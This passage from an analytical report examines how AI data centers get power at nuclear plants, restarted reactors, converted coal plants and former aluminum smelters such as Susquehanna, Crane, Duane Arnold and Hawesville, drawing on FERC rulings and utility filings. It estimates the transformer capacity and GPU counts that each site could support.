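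In November 2023 the protection failed. One reactor had an unplanned outage, and the co-located data center drew power from the grid for several hours, although the plant's owner had intended it to draw from the other reactor. This could happen because the data center's tap stays connected to the switchyard after the generator stops. PPL complained to FERC that in such an event, a load that neither it nor PJM could previously see would appear without notice. The owner paid for the power and installed additional equipment. It told FERC that if a reactor's output failed, redundant signals would now open an isolation breaker and cut off the data center.

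In June 2024 PJM asked FERC to raise the limit from 300 MW to 480 MW. PJM had studied the plan and found that the plant could send 480 MW to the data center without a material effect on the grid. Above that level, the plan would fail PJM's tests of whether power from generators could still reach customers, and the grid would need upgrades. The plant's owner had meanwhile proposed modifications that would let the plant physically deliver 960 MW.

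Permission therefore limited the load at Susquehanna more tightly than the equipment did. The agreement allowed 300 MW when the substations could probably deliver around 440 MW, and the study would have limited the load to 480 MW even with equipment for twice as much. An observer who knew only the transformers' ratings would have overestimated the cluster. Nor could anyone have inferred from the permitted load that Talen had planned a campus three times that size.

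Under the proposed agreement, if one reactor stopped, the other could supply the data center only with PJM's advance authorization, and the owner could not install equipment to switch the supply automatically. A cluster with this kind of backup has to shut down or run on its own generators while the operators arrange the transfer, even if it has spare step-down transformers.

### Why FERC refused the increase

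Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), which own utilities in PJM's territory, led the opposition. They argued that the data center would rely on the grid without paying for it, which could shift up to $140 million a year to other customers. That figure is what a 480 MW load running at 98 percent would pay under PPL's tariff, including transmission, distribution and taxes, or about $34 per megawatt-hour. The plant's owner answered that this was revenue PPL would forgo, not a cost, because PPL had built nothing to serve the data center. PPL thought the estimate was too high.

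The objection about physics seems stronger. Exelon and AEP pointed out that a nuclear plant can't operate without the grid, and that the data center's demand would vary while reactors normally hold a steady output. Other generators on PJM's system would have to make up the difference. Constellation, another owner of nuclear plants, replied that relays can disconnect a co-located load as soon as its generator trips, and that the generator receives any grid services in question. The isolation breaker addresses the worry about a repeat of what happened in November 2023, but it doesn't correct small mismatches between supply and demand while the reactor runs. PJM, which had filed the agreement, told a hearing in Maryland that a co-located load benefits from the grid in any configuration.

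FERC rejected the increase on November 1, 2024, by two votes to one, but it didn't settle these disputes. The majority concluded that PJM had not met its burden of showing that each departure from its standard agreement was necessary because of something particular to this connection, such as a specific reliability problem or a new legal question. Several of the new terms, including those on backup and outages, mirrored a guidance document that PJM had written for co-located loads in general, and other companies wanted similar arrangements. Fairness and reliability were mainly the opponents' concerns, although Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* describes the decision as being about them, and FERC left "multiple important questions unresolved".

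Commissioner Mark Christie, who voted with the majority, added that PJM could try again with a better record. He was concerned that approval would set a precedent for many similar projects. Chairman Willie Phillips dissented. He thought a "first of its kind" connection was the sort of case that deserved special terms, and PJM's study had shown that 480 MW needed no grid upgrades. He also called the rejection a risk to national security, arguing that American leadership in AI depends on reliable power for data centers. Christie replied that nothing in the record proved this.

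Phillips would have accepted the agreement and required PJM to file regular reports on how the arrangement worked, including its use of backup power. Those reports might have been more useful for monitoring the site than the original equipment order, because they would have shown how the load changed over time. The rejection left the earlier 300 MW limit in force and did not affect the transformers Talen had already installed.

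### The 2025 contract and the move to grid supply

Talen and Amazon then gave up on expanding behind the meter. Talen Energy (2025) announced on June 11 that it would supply Amazon with up to 1,920 MW through 2042. Deliveries are to reach between 840 and 1,200 MW in 2029 and the full amount by 2032. Amazon can use the power at any of its Pennsylvania sites, so the 1,920 MW doesn't measure the load at Susquehanna. The existing 300 MW arrangement would move to the front of the meter, with Talen as retail supplier and PPL delivering the power. Utility Dive reported that this structure doesn't need FERC approval.

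Amazon also gave up its option to stop at 480 MW, and Talen agreed to end the bitcoin mine's lease. A Talen executive told investors this would free land and infrastructure to power the Amazon campus quickly, according to Power Magazine. Reusing existing transformers here avoids an order for new ones. If the mine's reserved share was 200 MW, about 210 MVA of transformer capacity from the bitcoin years could pass to Amazon, enough for roughly 153,000 H100s.

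PPL Electric Utilities described the work for the move in August 2025. The plan has three connections, each to a substation that the customer builds and owns:

| Customer's substation | New line from PPL's switchyards | Planned in-service date |
|---|---|---|
| 230/69 kV, existing | 1.5 miles at 230 kV | April 2026 |
| 500/69 kV | 0.2 miles at 500 kV | April 2027 |
| 230/34 kV, new | 0.4 miles at 230 kV, two circuits | April 2028 |

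PPL estimated the cost at $30.2 million, of which the customer would pay $26.8 million. The first connection depends on the reactors' schedule. PPL planned to switch over the 230/69 kV substation while Unit 1 was down for maintenance in spring 2026, and the next such outage would not come until 2028.

The move changes the first substation's power source and billing but requires no replacement transformers, because PPL's new line ends at the same 230/69 kV substation that the reactor had supplied behind the meter. Co-location had not saved a transformer at the start. PPL mostly describes the 500/69 kV substation as existing, but one passage refers to a new substation that "will be located" beside the 500 kV yard. The most likely explanation is loose drafting, since Linxon's 2021 contract included a substation at these voltages.

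The 230/34 kV substation needs transformers for voltages that none of Linxon's substations used, because it skips the 69 kV stage and lowers the power directly to a voltage suitable for distribution around the site. PPL expected the customer's total load to start at 120 MW and reach about 1,440 MW by 2030, split among the three substations. That is 480 MW more than the campus's full potential of 960 MW in 2024, even if that figure included the new substation. The additional load requires 505 MVA of transformer capacity, which means four 168 MVA transformers under the N-1 rule. Amazon could order less capacity if it ran the older substations without redundancy.

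The utility may need a large transformer of its own. In a May 2026 planning document, PJM (2026) lists a new 500/230 kV transformer for PPL's 500 kV yard at Susquehanna. The document includes it with the work for a new customer, although PJM had by then moved it to a separate project. PJM does not name the customer or connect the transformer to Amazon. Still, the example shows how a transformer order can shift from the customer's substation to the utility's yard.

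The published power figures for the campus vary widely because they measure different things. The last column uses a design load of 1.31 kW per H100, including cooling.

| Figure | What it measures | Transformer capacity for that load, without spares | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 248 MW (2021) | Planned load of the first mine and data center | 261 MVA | 189,000 |
| 300 MW (2023) | Load allowed behind the meter | 316 MVA | 229,000 |
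| 480 MW (2024) | Load that PJM found acceptable without grid upgrades | 505 MVA | 366,000 |
| 960 MW (2024) | Potential redundant capacity of four substations | 1,011 MVA | 733,000 |
| 1,440 MW (2025) | Load requested from PPL by 2030 | 1,516 MVA | 1,100,000 |
| 1,920 MW (2025) | Contract for Amazon sites across Pennsylvania | Not a load at this site | Not a load at this site |

### FERC's rules for co-located loads and what they reveal

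PJM wrote its guidance document after almost two years of talks with its members had produced no rules for co-located loads. When it defended the Susquehanna agreement, PJM told FERC that some plant owners, though not Susquehanna's, believed they were free to add such loads without notifying PJM or the utility. A cluster connected without notice would leave no record of its load in grid filings, so the transformer signal would be most useful in such cases.

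In February 2025 FERC opened a review, under docket EL25-49, of whether PJM's tariff needed specific rules for loads at power plants. PJM replied in March that its tariff was adequate and already offered three routes. According to Power Magazine, the load can have its own point of interconnection, share the plant's with a separate meter, or buy from generation on its own site. PJM also sketched five other models, including service that operators could interrupt and one with relays to stop the load from taking grid energy. Two groups representing power generators wanted a 90-day settlement process to write rules. The Data Center Coalition, which includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, called the existing rules rigid and ambiguous. Talen supported PJM's decision not to propose new rules.

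In its December 2025 order in that docket, FERC found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because it lacked clear terms for plants that serve co-located loads, and directed PJM to add new kinds of transmission service. With firm contract demand, a customer reserves a fixed number of megawatts from the grid and must keep its draw within that amount. Non-firm contract demand is similar, but the grid operator can cut the supply when the grid is short of capacity. An interim non-firm service is for customers waiting for the upgrades that full service requires.

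Public filings show more about a customer in front of the meter. PPL Electric Utilities says it gives PJM the size, location and requested date of each new large load, then presents the need and a proposed solution at PJM's planning meetings. PPL's filing referred to Amazon's campus only as a customer in Salem Township, but the campus was easy to identify because the filing also gave the voltages at each substation and the planned growth in load, and mentioned the FERC dispute over the same site. The voltages and megawatts are enough to estimate the transformer capacity without help from the manufacturer, but not to determine how many transformers the customer bought or when it ordered them.

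Contract demand could be more misleading. Suppose a campus takes 480 MW from a reactor and reserves 100 MW from the grid as backup. A list of grid customers might show a 100 MW load, while the step-down transformers have to carry 480 MW. To find the rest of the load, an observer would have to check the plant's interconnection agreement for a drop in capacity rights, like the 148 MW drop at Susquehanna.

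## Records from other operating, restarted and retired power plants

Talen bought new step-down transformers for Susquehanna although two working reactors were next door. A closed plant might have more transformers available, because they no longer serve a generator. But the owner may have removed them, or they may be too worn to use. The best evidence comes from reactors whose owners want to restart them, because those owners have to describe the plant's condition to the NRC.

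### Montour, an operating gas plant

Talen also owns Montour, a 1,504 MW gas plant in Pennsylvania, where it hoped to attract a data center. Good (2026) reported for S&P Global that all three county commissioners voted on February 10, 2026, against Talen's request to rezone farmland near the plant, because of concerns about affordability and the environment. Talen calls the vote a short-term hurdle and still plans to sign a contract for 1 GW, with deliveries from 2028.

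The plan stalled over land before anyone had published an electrical design. If the data center had connected on the high-voltage side of the plant, as at Susquehanna, 1 GW would have required 1,053 MVA of step-down capacity, or five transformers of about 263 MVA each under the N-1 rule.

Talen's chief executive, Mark McFarland, said it was "almost irrelevant" whether the company signed the contract in 2026, since the customer would receive no power before 2028. But the date matters a great deal for the transformers, because with a four-year wait, a buyer who wanted them in 2028 had to order them in 2024. A developer can avoid this problem by paying for faster delivery or by reserving transformers before it has a customer. According to Good, analysts at Scotiabank said four gas plants that Talen had recently bought or was buying were attractive to data center companies, so equipment reserved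 for Montour could easily be used at another plant.

### Crane: new transformers for an almost intact reactor

Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania closed in September 2019 because it was losing money. Its owner, Constellation Energy, has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center and plans to restart it at 837 MW. Microsoft has agreed to buy the equivalent of its whole output for 20 years.

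The plant remained unusually intact after it closed. According to Constellation Energy's *Crane Clean Energy Center Environmental Report* (2025), the site had lost no major component, and the switchgear, the 13.8 kV and 4 kV buses and the "main transformer yard" were still in place. The company had also reviewed the main transformers and other large equipment, and concluded that each item was either fit to restore or had a suitable replacement plan.

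Constellation chose to replace the main transformers. Reuters' *Constellation Orders $100 Million Transformer for Three Mile Island Restart* (October 2024), published less than a month after the company announced the restart, described the transformer as probably the biggest single item the plant had to replace. World Nuclear News' *Three Mile Island restart project 'ahead of schedule'* later reported that the order was for three transformers and that a further $35 million was spent so they would arrive in 2026. The $100 million reported by Reuters therefore probably covers all three.

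Hyundai built the three transformers in South Korea. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TMI owner says Pa. nuclear plant is on track to reopen* (2026), Constellation expected them in late June 2026 and had reinforced the bridge to the island to bear their weight. It planned to install two later in the year and keep the third as a spare. If the two share the plant's output equally, each has to carry about 465 MVA at a generator power factor of 0.9. If one failed, the plant would lose half its output until the spare was installed, which should take far less time than waiting for a new one to be built and delivered. The operator of a cluster could likewise store a spare instead of installing enough capacity for N-1.

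Delivery was expected 20 months after the order was first reported, less than half the four-year wait that PwC's analysts gave. The extra $35 million presumably paid for some of that speed. If so, a well-funded buyer can shorten the time between order and delivery, which leaves less advance notice once an order is reported.

These are step-up transformers, so none of them will supply a cluster directly. *Former Power Plant Sites Prime for Data Center Development*, by Benedict, DiTullio and Duero of the engineering consultancy GAI, describes the restart as supplying a new data center, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the contract doesn't mean Microsoft will run wires to new facilities nearby. Microsoft's data centers take their power from the grid and need their own step-down transformers wherever they are. The restart has therefore added an order for large transformers without making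 any other order unnecessary.

### Duane Arnold: a live switchyard without the main transformer

Duane Arnold, a reactor of about 610 MW in Iowa, closed in August 2020 after a windstorm destroyed its cooling towers. Its owner, NextEra Energy, decided that repairs were not worthwhile, prepared the plant for long-term storage, and removed much more electrical equipment than Constellation had at Crane.

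NextEra Energy's *Submittal of Environmental Report in Support of Restart of Duane Arnold* (2025) lists the plant's large transformers and its connections to the switchyard among the items removed. The switchyard is still energized and connected to the 161 kV and 345 kV grids. NextEra is considering both voltages for the new link to the generator and may have to extend the switchyard. A NextEra manager confirmed at a public meeting that the generator's output transformer was gone, according to The Gazette's *NextEra to submit environmental review to nuclear regulators this fall* (2025).

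NextEra told FERC that replacement step-up transformers for the Duane Arnold nuclear plant would not arrive until 2028 (Power Engineering, *FERC Approves NextEra’s Request to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant*; Flin, 2025, *NextEra cleared to restart 601 MW Duane Arnold nuclear power plant*). The company had announced in January 2025 that it wanted to restart the reactor, so the wait for transformers alone ruled out a quick restart.

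The site closely resembles the hypothetical smelter whose owner kept the grid connection and scrapped the transformers. If a developer ran a 610 MW cluster from this switchyard instead of restarting the reactor, it could power about 466,000 H100s but would need 642 MVA of step-down capacity. The developer would have to buy all of that capacity, which under N-1 means three 321 MVA transformers. A transformer that links the 345 kV and 161 kV sides of such a yard would not help, because 161 kV is much too high to distribute among data halls.

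In October 2025 Google agreed to cover the cost of the plant's electricity. According to Google's *Our new agreement with NextEra Energy will bring Iowa’s only nuclear plant* (2025), the power will go to the regional grid to support the company's data centers in Iowa. One is under construction in southwest Cedar Rapids. Even the city's edge is about 8 miles from the reactor, beyond the 5 miles that EPRI gives as the practical limit for a co-located connection. As with Microsoft and Crane, the transformers at the plant and at the data centers are purchased separately.

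Iowa granted a certificate for the Duane Arnold nuclear restart in June 2026, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Iowa regulators clear key hurdle for Duane Arnold nuclear restart*, and the US Department of Energy's *EDF Project* page records a federal loan of up to $1.9 billion in September. The NRC still has to approve the restart, which Google expects in early 2029.

### Palisades

Palisades, in Michigan, is closest to running again. Its owner, Holtec, began loading fuel on August 30, 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Fuel loading process begins at Palisades* (2026). An incident with a fuel assembly then interrupted the work, and the NRC allowed Holtec to remove the tilted assembly by a different method, according to Nuclear News' *NRC allows alternate approach to removing tilted fuel assembly at Palisades*. The magazine reported on September 25 that the plant had connected to its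 switchyard.

That connection requires working transformers, which could be old or new. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* lists work on the turbine-generator and a new fuel-handling machine among the final large jobs, and Holtec International mentioned new meters in the switchyard. These details don't show whether Holtec kept the original main transformers, so Palisades can't yet be used as an example of reuse or replacement.

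### What survives when a plant closes

Transmission lines and the switchyard are the equipment most likely to remain after a plant retires. Several lines often meet at a large plant's switchyard, and the utility needs it to route power between them whether or not the plant runs. *Redeveloping Coal Power Plants* (2024), a guide from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, notes that retired coal plants often have more than one connection to the grid, which suits a data center's need for reliability.

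PNNL distinguishes between the physical equipment at a point of interconnection and the rights to use it. An owner can lose the rights even if the equipment is still there. After Duane Arnold closed, NextEra reassigned part of the plant's connection to planned solar farms. Utility Dive reported that the solar farms had to start operating by October 29, 2026 or lose their interconnection agreements. The reactor could not restart by then, so NextEra asked FERC for an exemption from the rules of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in Iowa and much of the central United States.

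MISO lets an owner replace an old generator with a new one without going through the full process for new connections if the replacement needs the same type and level of service. On August 25, 2025, FERC granted NextEra an exemption that let it use this route and merge the solar agreements with what remained of the reactor's own, for a total of up to 619 MW. Troutman Energy Report's *NextEra Receives FERC Waiver to Facilitate Nuclear Plant Restart in Iowa* (2025) gives the new deadline as December 31, 2029.

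Constellation had to get capacity rights for Crane from another plant. PJM had warned that Crane might not be able to connect until 2031, although Constellation's chief executive told investors that PJM usually starts with a long timeline and shortens it. In June 2026 FERC let the company transfer rights from Eddystone, its oil- and gas-burning plant near Philadelphia. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* puts the transfer at 760 MW, about nine-tenths of Crane's output. Eddystone stays open under a special federal permission, and its transformers are still in use even though the rights now belong to Crane, in another part of the state.

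These are rights to send power into the grid. A data center at a retired plant needs permission to draw power out, and the old agreement doesn't grant it. The same lines can carry power both ways, but the local grid may have relied on the plant's generators to support the voltage and supply nearby customers. A large load there after they close strains the system differently. PNNL expects that connecting a new load at an old site may require a study and some equipment upgrades, but should still be faster and cheaper than connecting at a new site. Benedict and his coauthors agree that old grid studies can shorten the process, even if engineers have to update them, and add that a study may lead to changes in the substation. Their firm sells such redevelopment work, so they have a reason to stress the advantages.

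A closed plant's export limit is at best a rough guide to how much power a hidden data center could draw at the site. With a 600 MW export agreement, a data center could draw 600 MW, or much less if the grid needs reinforcement first.

Of the equipment left at a closed plant, large transformers are the least dependable. They are worth money as spares or as scrap copper and steel, and an owner who leaves one in place remains responsible for many thousands of gallons of oil. An owner with several plants can also move a good unit to another site. A transformer that stays may be near the end of its life, especially if it has been unpowered for years. A visual survey could therefore be misleading. At Crane, for example, the transformer yard was still in place in October 2025, a year after Constellation had ordered replacements.

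Smaller equipment is more likely to remain usable after a plant closes, because the site still needs power for lighting, security and monitoring. Parts of Duane Arnold's internal electrical system have remained energized for these purposes. But as the circuit analysis showed, auxiliary transformers can supply tens of megawatts at most, and less where only a few remain.

A developer can often keep a retired plant's water intakes and industrial zoning. But air permits are often the first to end when a plant shuts down, according to Benedict and colleagues, so a developer who wants to burn gas on the site may have to apply for new ones. Contaminated land and ash ponds can also add time and cost.

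### Homer City and other coal plants

Homer City was the largest coal-fired plant in Pennsylvania until it closed in 2023. Blum (2025) reported in *How the AI data center boom is breathing new life* that developers plan to turn it into a campus of AI data centers with the country's largest gas plant, opening in 2027. They most want to keep the grid connection, which can spare a project about two years of waiting. Another group plans a similar conversion at Bruce Mansfield, a coal plant about 85 miles to the west that closed in 2019 and will reopen as the Shippingport Power Station.

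The gas company EQT is to supply the two sites with 1.5 billion cubic feet a day. An efficient new gas plant burns roughly 7 cubic feet per kilowatt-hour, so that supply could support about 9 GW of continuous generation:

1,500,000,000 / (24 × 7) ≈ 8,900,000 kW.

At a generator power factor of 0.85, raising all of this power to a higher voltage would take about 10,500 MVA of transformers. The old coal units' step-up transformers could supply part of this capacity only if their voltages and ratings suited the new turbines. They could also run in reverse to bring grid power to the data centers if the switchgear and grounding were changed to suit. Blum doesn't mention transformers, so it's unclear from his account whether either kind of reuse is planned or whether the old transformers are still there.

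Xcel Energy, a utility, has converted its Harrington coal plant in Texas to gas and has nearly finished converting Pawnee in Colorado. If a conversion only alters the boilers, the generators and their step-up transformers can stay. A data center beside such a plant would be in the same position as the one at Susquehanna, because the transformers would still be needed to export power.

Delayed closures also keep transformers in use. Brandon Shores in Maryland was due to close in 2025 but will run until 2029 to help meet rising demand, so its equipment won't be available for reuse until four years after the original closing date.

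Google's data center at Widows Creek in Alabama is the closest match to a cluster on an inherited connection. The coal plant there retired in 2015, the same year Google chose the site. According to PNNL, Google built on utility land next to the old plant, reused the plant's point of interconnection to draw from the grid, and bought solar power from nearby projects. Google invested $980 million. PNNL does not give the load in megawatts or say where the transformers came from. Its description fits new step-down transformers connected to the old switchyard as well as it fits transformers taken over from the coal plant.

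### The sites compared

In the table, "not disclosed" means that the information is missing from the accounts by Good, Blum or PNNL. An owner's filings may still include it, so the entry is not evidence that anyone reused a transformer. For Palisades, "not established" means the same.

| Plant | Megawatts | Connection type | Existing equipment kept | New transformers or substations ordered | Date | Status |
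|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montour, gas, operating | 1,504 (plant); 1,000 (planned contract) | Not disclosed | Whole plant still in use | Not disclosed | Rezoning refused February 2026 | Talen still seeking a contract for 2028 |
| Crane, nuclear | 837 | Exports to grid; Microsoft contract | Switchgear, 13.8 kV and 4 kV buses, transformer yard | Three main transformers, including a spare | Ordered by October 2024, due June 2026 | Restart planned for 2027 |
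| Duane Arnold, nuclear | About 610 | Exports to grid; Google contract | Energized switchyard, 161 kV and 345 kV ties | Step-up transformers | Due 2028 | Restart planned for early 2029, subject to NRC approval |
| Palisades, nuclear | About 800 | Exports to grid | Turbine-generator; main transformers not established | Not established | Fuel loading began August 2026 | Incident interrupted fuel loading |
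| Homer City, coal to gas | About 9,000 with Shippingport, estimated from gas supply | On-site gas plant with a grid connection | Grid connection; transformers not disclosed | Not disclosed | Coal plant closed 2023 | Opening planned for 2027 |
| Widows Creek, coal | Not disclosed | Draws from grid | Point of interconnection; transformers not disclosed | Not disclosed | Google chose the site in 2015 | Data center built |

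A single documented site can show that a design is possible and what it requires. Widows Creek does this for a data center on a retired plant's grid connection, and Crane and Duane Arnold do it for restarts. None of the six sites is a documented case of a cluster running on a closed plant's large transformers, so the case for running a step-up transformer in reverse at hundreds of megawatts still rests on circuit analysis.

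The same records are not enough to estimate how common reuse is. Crane and Duane Arnold are the only two plants where it's clear what happened to the main transformers, and both owners had to buy new ones. Even if half of all closed plants had usable transformers, two plants picked at random would both lack them a quarter of the time. These two are also not a random sample, since both are large single reactors that closed within a year of each other. Many coal plants have several smaller generators, each with its own transformer, so they may be more likely to have some that still work.

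Publicity also skews the evidence. A $100 million transformer that needs a stronger bridge gets news coverage, but an owner has little reason to announce that an old transformer is back in service, which would make reuse look rarer than it is. Developers, however, like to advertise a site's "existing infrastructure" because it suggests a fast start, and the phrase can mean anything from a complete substation to a right-of-way with a few towers.

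## Records from former smelters, factories and cryptocurrency mines

A data center at a retired power plant needs new permission to draw power. A closed smelter has a more useful grid connection, because the utility built it to deliver hundreds of megawatts day and night. The smelter's transformers are less promising, because most of its power is converted to direct current and a data center has no use for much of the conversion equipment.

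Operators can reuse an industrial site in three ways. In full reuse, the cluster runs entirely on the existing step-down transformers. In partial reuse, the existing transformers carry part of the load and the operator adds new ones. In connection-only reuse, the operator keeps the lines, the high-voltage breakers and the permission to draw power, but has to buy as much step-down transformer capacity as for a cluster on undeveloped land.

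### How a smelter uses its power

A smelter makes aluminum by passing direct current through large cells, called pots, which hold dissolved aluminum oxide. Each pot needs only about 4.5 volts, so engineers connect hundreds in series, in a row called a potline, and send one very large current through them.

The former Intalco smelter in Washington State gives an idea of the scale. According to Bell, in *From smelters to servers*, it had 720 pots in three potlines and could make 279,000 metric tons of aluminum a year. Bell puts energy use at smelters like Hawesville at 15 to 16 megawatt-hours per ton, so the average load would have been about

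279,000 × 15.5 / 8,760 ≈ 494 MW,

or 165 MW per potline. With 240 pots in series, a potline needs about 1,080 volts, which makes the current roughly 150,000 amperes.

Rectifiers supply this current by converting alternating current to direct current. Each rectifier has its own transformer with an output of around a thousand volts, and several of these sets feed a potline in parallel. In some smelters, main transformers lower the transmission voltage to 13.8 or 34.5 kV to supply the rectifier transformers. In others, the rectifier transformers connect directly to the transmission voltage, and only the cranes, pumps and casting furnaces have a medium-voltage supply.

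For a data center, this difference in layout matters more than the smelter's size. Suppose two smelters each drew 482 MW. At a power factor of 0.95, the one with main transformers had at least 507 MVA of main transformer capacity, and a data center could use all of it if the transformers still work. At the other, a data center could use only the auxiliary transformers, which might supply tens of megawatts.

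| Smelter equipment | Use to a data center |
|---|---|
| Transmission lines, high-voltage breakers and busbars | Usable up to their ratings |
| Main transformers with a medium-voltage output | Usable if their voltage and condition are suitable |
| Auxiliary transformers | Usable for small loads |
| Capacitors and harmonic filters | Possibly usable after engineers retune them |
| Rectifier transformers | Not usable, because the output voltage is too low |
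| Rectifiers, direct-current busbars and pots | Not usable |

A rectifier transformer of 45 MVA with an output of 900 volts delivers about 29,000 amperes. No practical cable system could spread that current across a campus, and raising the output voltage would require rebuilding the windings. A potline's rectifiers are also a poor match for some new data center designs that distribute direct current at around 800 volts, even though the voltages are close. The rectifiers hold one current steady through a series circuit, while server racks connect in parallel and need power at a steady voltage and in much smaller blocks.

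Even if a smelter has main transformers, they may be in too poor a condition to reuse. A potline runs at nearly full load all year, so heat will have aged the transformers' insulation. But smelters usually have spare rectifier sets, because the metal in the pots can freeze if the power fails for more than a few hours. The same risk gives owners good reason to buy spare main transformers. A substation with spare main transformers could supply a data center at the smelter's full former load under the N-1 rule.

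### Hawesville

Century Aluminum ran its smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, from 1969 until 2022, when it stopped production because of high electricity prices. On February 2, 2026, it sold the site to TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company that has moved into data centers. Century keeps a minority stake in the project (Ritenbaugh, *Alcoa courts data center industry*). According to federal filings described in *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* (Plautz, 2026), TeraWulf acquired high-voltage lines, an energized substation and a connection to the regional grid, with about 480 MW available and the potential for more.

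CNA's *TeraWulf jumps on $19 billion data center lease deal with Anthropic* reported on July 6 that the site's previously undisclosed tenant was the AI developer Anthropic, which had signed a 20-year lease. WEKU (2026) reported in August that the Kentucky Public Service Commission had approved TeraWulf's use of the existing 482 MW connection.

In Big Rivers' *Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026), the regional power cooperative agrees to deliver up to 482 MW at 161 kV over five circuits. That is about 96 MW per circuit, or 120 MW with one out of service, a modest load for a line at that voltage. The contract treats the equipment needed to deliver the full 482 MW as already in place. The site also keeps its old status as a load on the MISO network. Big Rivers had maintained the capacity since the smelter closed, even though the closure had cost it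 about $40 million in transmission revenue, as TeraWulf noted in an energy plan for the state.

Big Rivers' responsibility ends where the five circuits meet the customer's busbars, still at 161 kV. All the equipment that lowers the voltage is on TeraWulf's side, so the cooperative would have no reason to record its purchase. In its *Response to the Initial Data Requests of the Attorney General* (2026), Big Rivers states under oath that the project adds no significant transmission assets to its balance sheet. This is good evidence that Big Rivers isn't buying a large transformer for the site at its own expense, but the statement would still be true if TeraWulf ordered 500 MVA of transformers.

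The phrase "energized substation" doesn't establish that a site has usable main transformers either. Duane Arnold's switchyard was still live after NextEra had removed the plant's main transformers. At Hawesville, the phrase could refer to main transformers ready for use, a few auxiliary units that power the lights, or only live busbars. TeraWulf writes of repurposing "existing transmission infrastructure", a term that usually covers lines and high-voltage switching equipment and often excludes a customer's own transformers. The company is also demolishing parts of the smelter and may be removing some of the electrical equipment too.

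The schedule is consistent with reuse but does not establish it. Big Rivers (2026) told the commission that load would begin in September 2027 and reach 482 MW by the end of that year, 19 to 23 months after the purchase. That is about half the four-year wait for a high-capacity transformer, but Constellation expected its new transformers at Crane 20 months after the order became public. A rush order placed at the time of the purchase could therefore arrive soon after the first load.

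TeraWulf's second Kentucky project further weakens the schedule as evidence. In May 2026 the company announced a data center at EastPark, an industrial park on the other side of the state, with 500 MW of load planned for the second half of 2028. The state once tried and failed to attract an aluminum mill to the park, according to a Kentucky Lantern article in Hoptown Chronicle, so TeraWulf is unlikely to find 500 MVA of old transformers there. It still expects to have the power 25 to 31 months after the announcement. If TeraWulf can get new transformers this quickly for EastPark, or has already reserved them, it can probably do the same for its first Kentucky site.

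TeraWulf might also avoid large transformers altogether. The campus has two buildings, and if they share the load equally, each needs about 254 MVA. Four 85 MVA transformers per building would meet the N-1 rule.

Reusing old transformers would help TeraWulf mainly by saving time. The lease is worth about $19 billion over 20 years, or $79 million a month. Constellation spent about $135 million on Crane's three transformers, each probably larger than any that Hawesville needs. TeraWulf would lose more than that in rent if it had to wait two months for new transformers. If the smelter's own transformers work, it makes sense to begin operating with them.

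It makes less sense to depend on the old transformers for 20 years. A transformer from 1969 would be 58 years old when the first load arrives, and Anthropic plans to put about $10 billion of computing equipment behind it. It would be sensible to start on the old units and order replacements at once. The cluster could then be running before the new transformers arrived, so an observer who relied on their delivery to estimate when it started would guess too late a date.

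TeraWulf may not need full redundancy. If MISO declares its most severe level of grid emergency, Big Rivers can cut off the data center before almost any other customer. In Big Rivers' *Response to Commission Staff’s Second Request for Information* (2026), TeraWulf states that it will keep 10 MW of emergency generation on site for network rooms and building systems. This is 2 percent of the load, so most of the servers would have no backup generator. A tenant that accepts those terms might also accept a yard without a spare transformer, and then an old set of transformers of just over 500 MVA would be enough.

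The planned computing load has grown while the grid connection stayed the same. Big Rivers gave the computing load as 370 MW in June, and CNA reported 401 MW in July. If the total is still 482 MW, TeraWulf has reduced its allowance for cooling and losses from 30 percent of the computing load to 20 percent. At the design load of 1.31 kW per H100, 482 MW could run about 368,000 of them. Under the contract, TeraWulf must pay for at least 482 MW during the first six years even if it uses less, so a smaller cluster would not show up in its billed demand.

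Hawesville is therefore a confirmed case of reusing a grid connection. It could be partial or even full reuse, but that depends on whether transformers are present and what condition they are in, which nobody has established publicly.

### Alcoa's ten sites and other closed smelters

Alcoa, the largest US aluminum producer, wants to sell ten closed sites and raise $500 million to $1 billion over five years. Bloomberg Law's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site to Bitcoin Miner* (2026) calls them all former smelters, but Bell's descriptions include a storage site for refinery waste and a plant that made aluminum fluoride, a smelting ingredient. A dash in the table means Bell gives no information.

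| Site | Former use | Condition | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massena East, New York | Smelter | Last potlines closed 2014 | About 150 MW, estimated from output |
| Alcoa, Tennessee | Smelter | Potlines shut 2010 | About 515 MW, estimated from output |
| Wenatchee, Washington | Smelter | Idle since 2015 | Contract for 26 percent of two hydropower projects |
| Longview, Washington | Smelter and cable mill | Storage; demolition proposed | – |
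| Addy, Washington | Magnesium smelter | Closed since 2001 | – |
| Badin, North Carolina | Smelter | Demolished by 2012 | – |
| Point Comfort, Texas | Smelter, later alumina refinery | Closed 2019; demolition under way | – |
| Copano, Texas | Refinery waste storage | Cleanup obligations | – |
| Fort Meade, Florida | Aluminum fluoride plant | Production stopped 2001 | – |
| Arkansas | – | – | – |

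The two estimates are annual capacity multiplied by 15.5 megawatt-hours per ton. They show roughly how much power the smelters used to draw, not how much the grid would deliver now. Massena East's figure covers only its last two potlines, since Alcoa had closed another a year earlier. In Tennessee, Alcoa ran four dams with a combined capacity of 366 MW and sent their power to the smelter over dedicated lines. The smelter also bought power from the Tennessee Valley Authority.

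Few of these sites seem suitable for full reuse. Demolition is complete at Badin and under way at Point Comfort. Most of the others have been idle for more than a decade, so working transformers are unlikely to remain. Alcoa can mainly offer land and a location on a strong part of the grid. Massena East, for example, is connected through the New York Power Authority to a large hydropower plant, but Alcoa's working smelter next door uses power from the same area.

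Massena East is also the site closest to a sale. Alcoa's chief executive, Bill Oplinger, told Bloomberg on April 17, 2026, that the company was close to a deal with NYDIG, a bitcoin mining firm, and expected to finish it around midyear. Ritenbaugh had earlier reported Oplinger's prediction that a first site would sell by the end of June and become a data center, and that two more might follow quickly. If he meant Massena East, the buyer may first use it to mine bitcoin. A bitcoin mine would need alternating-current transformers in place of the smelter's rectifier equipment, and if the site later switched to AI, it would already have those transformers.

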